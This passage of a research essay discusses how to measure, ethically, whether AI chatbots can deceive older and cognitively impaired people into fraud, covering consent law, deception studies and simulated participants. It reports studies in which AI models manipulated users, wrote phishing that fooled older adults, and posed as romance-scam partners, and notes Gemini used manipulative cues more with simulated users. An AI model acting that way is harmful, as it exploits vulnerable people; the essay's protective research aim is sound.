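Before assigning anyone to a chatbot, researchers should measure the traits most likely to affect susceptibility. Beach and colleagues found that people who rated scams as more credible tended to have poorer memory and reasoning, lower numeracy and financial literacy, and more loneliness, impulsivity and depression. Researchers should also measure digital skill. In *Accessibility and generalizability*, Munger, Gopal and colleagues repeated two social media experiments with enough older people to test whether age and digital literacy changed the effect, and found that they did in one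 of them. Three extra minutes of questions at £12 an hour cost 60p per person, or £600 for 1,000 participants before platform fees.

Finally, the developer should limit its claim to the people it tested and show how much the others could matter. If a study finds a compliance rate *r* and a share *m* of the target population had no chance of taking part, the true rate lies between

(1 − *m*) × *r* and (1 − *m*) × *r* + *m*,

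even before sampling error. With a measured rate of 2.5% and 5% of people missing, that is anywhere from 2.4% to 7.4%. A developer with this result could truthfully report that its model deceived 2.5% of the adults on one online panel. It could not report that the model deceives fewer than 5% of adults.

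## Can the most susceptible people be tested ethically?

People with failing memory or judgement are hard to recruit, and an ethics board may not let researchers test them. They may not understand what they are agreeing to, and a false warning about their pension could frighten them badly. Sabour and colleagues avoided these problems by accepting only people who reported no physical or mental illness. But fraudsters will still call the people whom studies exclude, and nobody will know how much AI has added to the danger.

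### The same dispute in medicine

Medical researchers have argued about this for decades. Drug trials long left out many older patients, whose other illnesses and medicines complicate the results. Doctors then prescribed the drugs to 85-year-olds based on evidence from much younger people.

Later rules made researchers justify such exclusions. ICH E7, a 1993 international guideline, called for drug companies to include older patients in trials, and suggested at least 100 for a drug that many old people use. Since January 2019 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, has expected studies to include people of all ages unless there is a scientific or ethical reason not to. It also requires researchers to report participants' ages, which DeepMind's manipulation study did not do.

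The rules for people who can't consent are stricter. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows research on them only if it concerns their condition and would be less effective with people who can consent. If participants don't stand to benefit, researchers must be studying the causes, treatment or care of the condition, and the risk must be negligible. Researchers must consult a relative or someone else who cares about the person, and stop if the person seems to object.

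A fraud test would usually fall under this last, strictest standard, because a fake scam offers its target little except practice, while a trial drug may help the patient who takes it. The test could still count as research on care, since families need to know how much control over money they can safely leave with someone.

### Consent to being deceived

Describing a fraud test honestly to participants beforehand would spoil it. American rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. "Minimal" means no greater than the risks of daily life, which for many older people already include scam calls. Researchers should explain the deception to participants afterwards where appropriate.

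The board that approved Gressel and colleagues' week-long romance-scam experiment reasoned similarly. Participants didn't know that one of their two chat partners was an AI, but the board considered this no riskier than ordinary online messaging, where people are often unsure who they are talking to. It also accepted that the study couldn't work without deception. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, read the chats twice a day and had rules for stopping a conversation. They report no harm, but their volunteers came from a university community and its networks.

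Yu and colleagues went further in the Rush experiment with the fake government agency. Participants had agreed to join a study of ageing with yearly examinations, but the researchers did not ask for fresh consent to the deception. The researchers planned to hold a discussion and a talk on fraud afterwards, but the pandemic disrupted this, and the debriefing was still in progress when the paper appeared in September 2023, almost two years after the first letters were sent.

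Some participants may have spent much of that time believing that someone had tampered with their pension records. The participants' average age was nearly 86. If 8% of them died each year, a plausible rate at that age, roughly 100 of the 644 would have died before the paper appeared, perhaps without learning the truth. The experiment began in October 2021, well into the pandemic, so the researchers could have prepared a debriefing by post or telephone.

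This arrangement worked well for measurement, though, because no consent form put people on guard and wary people couldn't refuse to take part. The only wary people missing were those who had already left the cohort. Of the 771 eligible members who had not died, 100 had withdrawn or declined further contact.

Heiding and Lermen told their older volunteers that they were joining a behavioural study on emails, but not that some of the emails would be phishing. Anyone who clicked a link immediately saw a page explaining the study. This is much safer than a debriefing that may come years later, and several participants said they appreciated the lesson. The paper describes no such explanation for the 96 people who didn't click.

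But both choices could change the measured rate. Mentioning emails may have put people on guard. Because the explanation came immediately, anyone who clicked on the first email knew about the test before the next one arrived, and could warn friends at the same computer club. All 12 clicks came from different people, but the study couldn't show who would have clicked again without the explanation. Delaying the explanation until the last email, a few days later, would have measured this at little extra risk, since the links were harmless.

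### People who cannot consent, or will forget

Someone diagnosed with dementia may still be able to consent. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person can make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Retaining it for a short time can be enough. Someone might therefore be able to consent to a ten-minute telephone study but not to a complicated drug trial. Researchers often check by asking the person to explain the study in their own words, but in a deceptive study the person may only be repeating a cover story.

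*Advance consent* could help. People with early cognitive decline, or none, would agree that researchers may send them a realistic but harmless test at some point in the next two years, and that testing may continue if their memory gets worse. Most of the Rush participants with dementia had presumably joined before they developed it, but they had not agreed to anything this specific. The law may still require someone else's approval once a person loses capacity.

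Advance consent could distort a comparison between people with good and bad memories. Suppose that without a warning, 10% of unimpaired people and 20% of impaired people would comply. The impaired people forget the warning they got when they consented, but the unimpaired people remember it, and half of those who would have complied become suspicious and refuse. The study then finds 5% and 20%, so impaired people look four times as susceptible when they are really twice as susceptible. Leaving several months between consent and the test would reduce this problem, and researchers could ask afterwards who had remembered.

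Dementia trials often require a *study partner*, usually a spouse or adult child who knows the participant well. In a fraud study, the partner could watch for distress and repeat the debriefing. But this requirement would exclude people who live alone and have nobody to ask, and they may be at the greatest risk. Partners may also give the test away. If a participant rings her daughter to ask whether a caller is genuine, researchers should record the call as a result, because many people avoid fraud this way. The daughter can't react naturally if she already knows about the test, so someone else might have to approve the participant's enrolment.

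An ordinary debriefing relies on people remembering it. Someone with dementia may forget the explanation but remain anxious. In *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) found that patients who had watched sad film clips stayed sad even though they remembered little of the clips. The compulsory quiz at the end of DeepMind's debriefing tests whether someone understands the explanation at that moment, but not whether they will remember it the next day.

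A written explanation and a second call would help, but it is safer to design the test so that it doesn't leave people worried. The caller could end every conversation by telling the person that the records are in order and there is nothing they need to do. Even a debriefing can upset people. One participant in Gressel and colleagues' study, who had no known impairment, wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

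### Harmless substitutes for a loss

Researchers can't take people's savings, so they measure something less harmful. In the Rush experiment, some people gave part of their Social Security number. A caller could avoid collecting such information by interrupting people as soon as they start to give it and recording only that they were willing.

Gressel and colleagues had each chat partner ask the participant to install a harmless app. But the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity app, so the difference between the apps may explain some of the AI's greater success. The request needs to be the same in both conditions.

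Using invented organisations could also make people look more susceptible than they are. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to donate to fictitious campaign groups, and didn't let them leave the browser window to look the groups up. Outside the laboratory, looking up a charity is one of the best defences against a fake one, so the rule could have the largest effect on people who normally check.

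Changes of opinion are even safer to measure. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) uses moral judgements. It describes two opposing theories of how older people respond to a chatbot's argument. They may avoid the effort of engaging with it, or they may let the chatbot think for them. The researchers predict the second, especially among people with lower cognitive functioning. Measuring moral judgements can test who defers to a chatbot without frightening anyone, but changing one's mind about a moral dilemma is very different from sending money.

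Researchers can also tell participants that a fraud is simulated. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026), an educational study, some older people played the target of a simulated fraudster. Some felt more confident afterwards and others felt worried. People who know they are practising will be more alert than usual, so such exercises are better for teaching than for estimating risk.

### A guide to the easiest targets

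A good study of susceptibility could also help fraudsters. Sabour and colleagues published the prompts for their manipulative chatbots, arguing that other researchers need them and that giving a chatbot a simple hidden aim worked about as well as giving it a list of tactics. Heiding and Lermen published a phishing email that had fooled older people and the request that produced it.

Publishing the finding that people with dementia are easier to deceive would tell scammers little, since they already look for vulnerable people. It would be more dangerous to publish which phrases in a conversation best predict that a particular person will pay, because better targeting can produce more victims. Researchers could publish compliance rates for broad groups and share the scripts and individual predictors only with people who need them to check the results.

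### Can a language model play the victim?

Simulated participants avoid all these risks, because nobody gets hurt. The difficulty is knowing whether they respond like the people they represent.

Language models are better at imitating averages than individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 19 studies in which models answered as "digital twins" of real people, using detailed information about each. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged about 0.2, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins also varied less than real people do. Simulated samples would therefore tend to contain too few unusually susceptible people, and to be wrong about who they are.

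Narrow groups are especially hard to simulate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites industry tests in which accuracy fell as the target group became smaller. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) notes that plausible simulated answers can still get the differences between groups wrong.

When models imitate old age, they may be using a stereotype. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had models rate the emotional effect of pictures while imagining that they were older. Asking them to imagine being "retired", with no age given, changed the ratings of much the same pictures as giving an age did (a typical correlation of 0.75) and brought a similar increase in words about memory. This suggests that the models were playing a familiar role, though it doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. Models might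 imitate an 85-year-old with failing judgement in much the same way as one who still manages a business.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared one generic simulated user with real people asking an AI agent for help with retail orders. The average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulated user and with real people was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

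Age made less difference. Among the Standard English speakers, the gap was 13.0 points for those aged 18 to 34 and 14.5 for those over 55. But each age group had only about 40 people doing four tasks each, split over six levels of difficulty. Chance could produce a gap of up to about 8 points in a group of that size, so we can't tell from these data whether the simulation was worse for older people. The oldest group also started at 55, so its results tell us little about people in their eighties.

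Several teams have built simulated patients with dementia or milder impairment, mostly to train carers and clinicians. In *Beyond Prompt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of healthy and impaired responses, because real clinical conversations are scarce and sensitive. They calculated the average difference in another model's internal activity between the healthy and impaired responses, then added that difference to the model's activity as it generated text. Adding it at more words makes the impairment look worse. Zhang and colleagues say this severity setting doesn't correspond directly to scores on a clinical memory test.

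Human raters found these patients somewhat more authentic than those from earlier methods. Participants also rated the realism of the simulator in *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026), while experts, medical students and language models judged *DemMA* (2026), a simulated patient that also describes gestures and facial expressions. Sounding like a patient may be enough for training a nurse, but it doesn't show that the simulation would send money to a fraudster when a real patient would. If a model has learned that people with dementia are gullible, its simulated patient will be gullible whether or not real patients are.

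Before using a simulation to make other predictions, researchers could check whether it reproduces two results from the Rush experiment. People with dementia engaged with the fake agency less often than others did, but those who did engage fell for its story more often. The model should not have had access to the published results, or it might simply repeat them.

A simulated listener can also change how the persuader behaves. In DeepMind's study, Gemini used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated users as with real ones, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate them. The two conditions still ranked in the same order as they did with real users. In a third condition, where the model was told to help a simulated user reach a decision, only 1.9% of its responses contained such cues. Such tests are therefore useful for finding instructions that make a model more manipulative,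 but not for estimating how many people it would deceive. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which tested scams between language models, acknowledges that real susceptibility varies with age, financial literacy and technical familiarity.

### Transcripts and records

Researchers can also ask people to rate transcripts of past conversations. This exposes nobody to deception, but raters often disagree about what counts as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues measured agreement on a small set of difficult responses, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.15 between experts and a language model judge, and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. Even if raters agreed perfectly, their ratings would not show whether a manipulative message would work.

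Asking susceptible people themselves would be more informative. People with mild impairment could rate how believable AI-written messages are, as older adults did for ordinary scams in a study by Beach and colleagues. They would know throughout that nobody was trying to deceive them, although being asked to judge believability would also make them more suspicious than usual.

Records of real fraud involve real losses, but they depend on victims noticing and admitting what happened. Yu and colleagues point out that older people may forget a fraud, or hide it for fear of losing their independence. In the Rush experiment, 6.7% of the people who fell for the fake agency had said beforehand that they had been defrauded, compared with 12.6% of those who engaged but stayed sceptical. The difference could be due to chance, but selecting people who reported past fraud would clearly not have been an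 easy way to find those most at risk. Bank records would include payments that the customer never recognised as fraud, but they rarely show what the fraudster said or whether AI was involved.

Researchers could also test a protection instead of an attack. They could randomly offer some people with cognitive impairment a call blocker or a delay on large transfers while others keep their usual arrangements, then compare how much each group loses to real fraudsters. If 6% of the comparison group lost money in a year and the safeguard halved that, the study would need about 750 people in each group. It would measure how much fraud these people already face and how much of it the safeguard prevents, but not how much AI contributes. Researchers would not have to deceive anyone, and they could give the comparison group the safeguard at the end of the year.
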